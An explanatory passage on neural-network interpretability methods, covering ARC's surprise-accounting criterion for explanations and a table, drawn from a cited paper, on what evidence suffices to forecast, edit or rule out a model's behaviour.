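Under surprise accounting, a look-up table is a good explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total surprise, as might be the case for a network that has memorised unrelated facts. If the network has learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total. ARC demonstrated the method on a network with a few dozen gates, and was still designing algorithms to find such explanations in realistic neural networks.

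### Matching evidence to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the test to suit the purpose of an explanation. Describing normal behaviour requires only observations, predicting behaviour in new settings requires tests on new kinds of input, and controlling behaviour requires interventions. Ruling out a behaviour is harder than any of these because a single exception would make the claim false. Showing that no smaller circuit suffices is hard for the same reason.

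| Use | Evidence required | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast familiar cases | Accurate probabilities on new cases of the same kind, compared with a simple baseline. No internal evidence is necessary. | A good fit to the cases used for fitting |
| Forecast under distribution shift | Successful predictions on kinds of input held out from fitting. If the forecast relies on a mechanism, interventions showing that the network still uses it on such inputs. | A certificate that covers only the original inputs |
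| Edit the model | Trials of the planned edit on new inputs, compared with random edits of the same size, and checks for side effects. To support a mechanistic claim as well, a correct prediction that trial and error would not have given. | A high faithfulness score, or a probe that reads the relevant information |
| Rule out a behaviour | A check of every possible input, or a proof that covers every input and every part that can affect the output. Random tests can only show that the behaviour is rare on inputs like those tested. | A circuit that explains the normal behaviour, however faithful it is |
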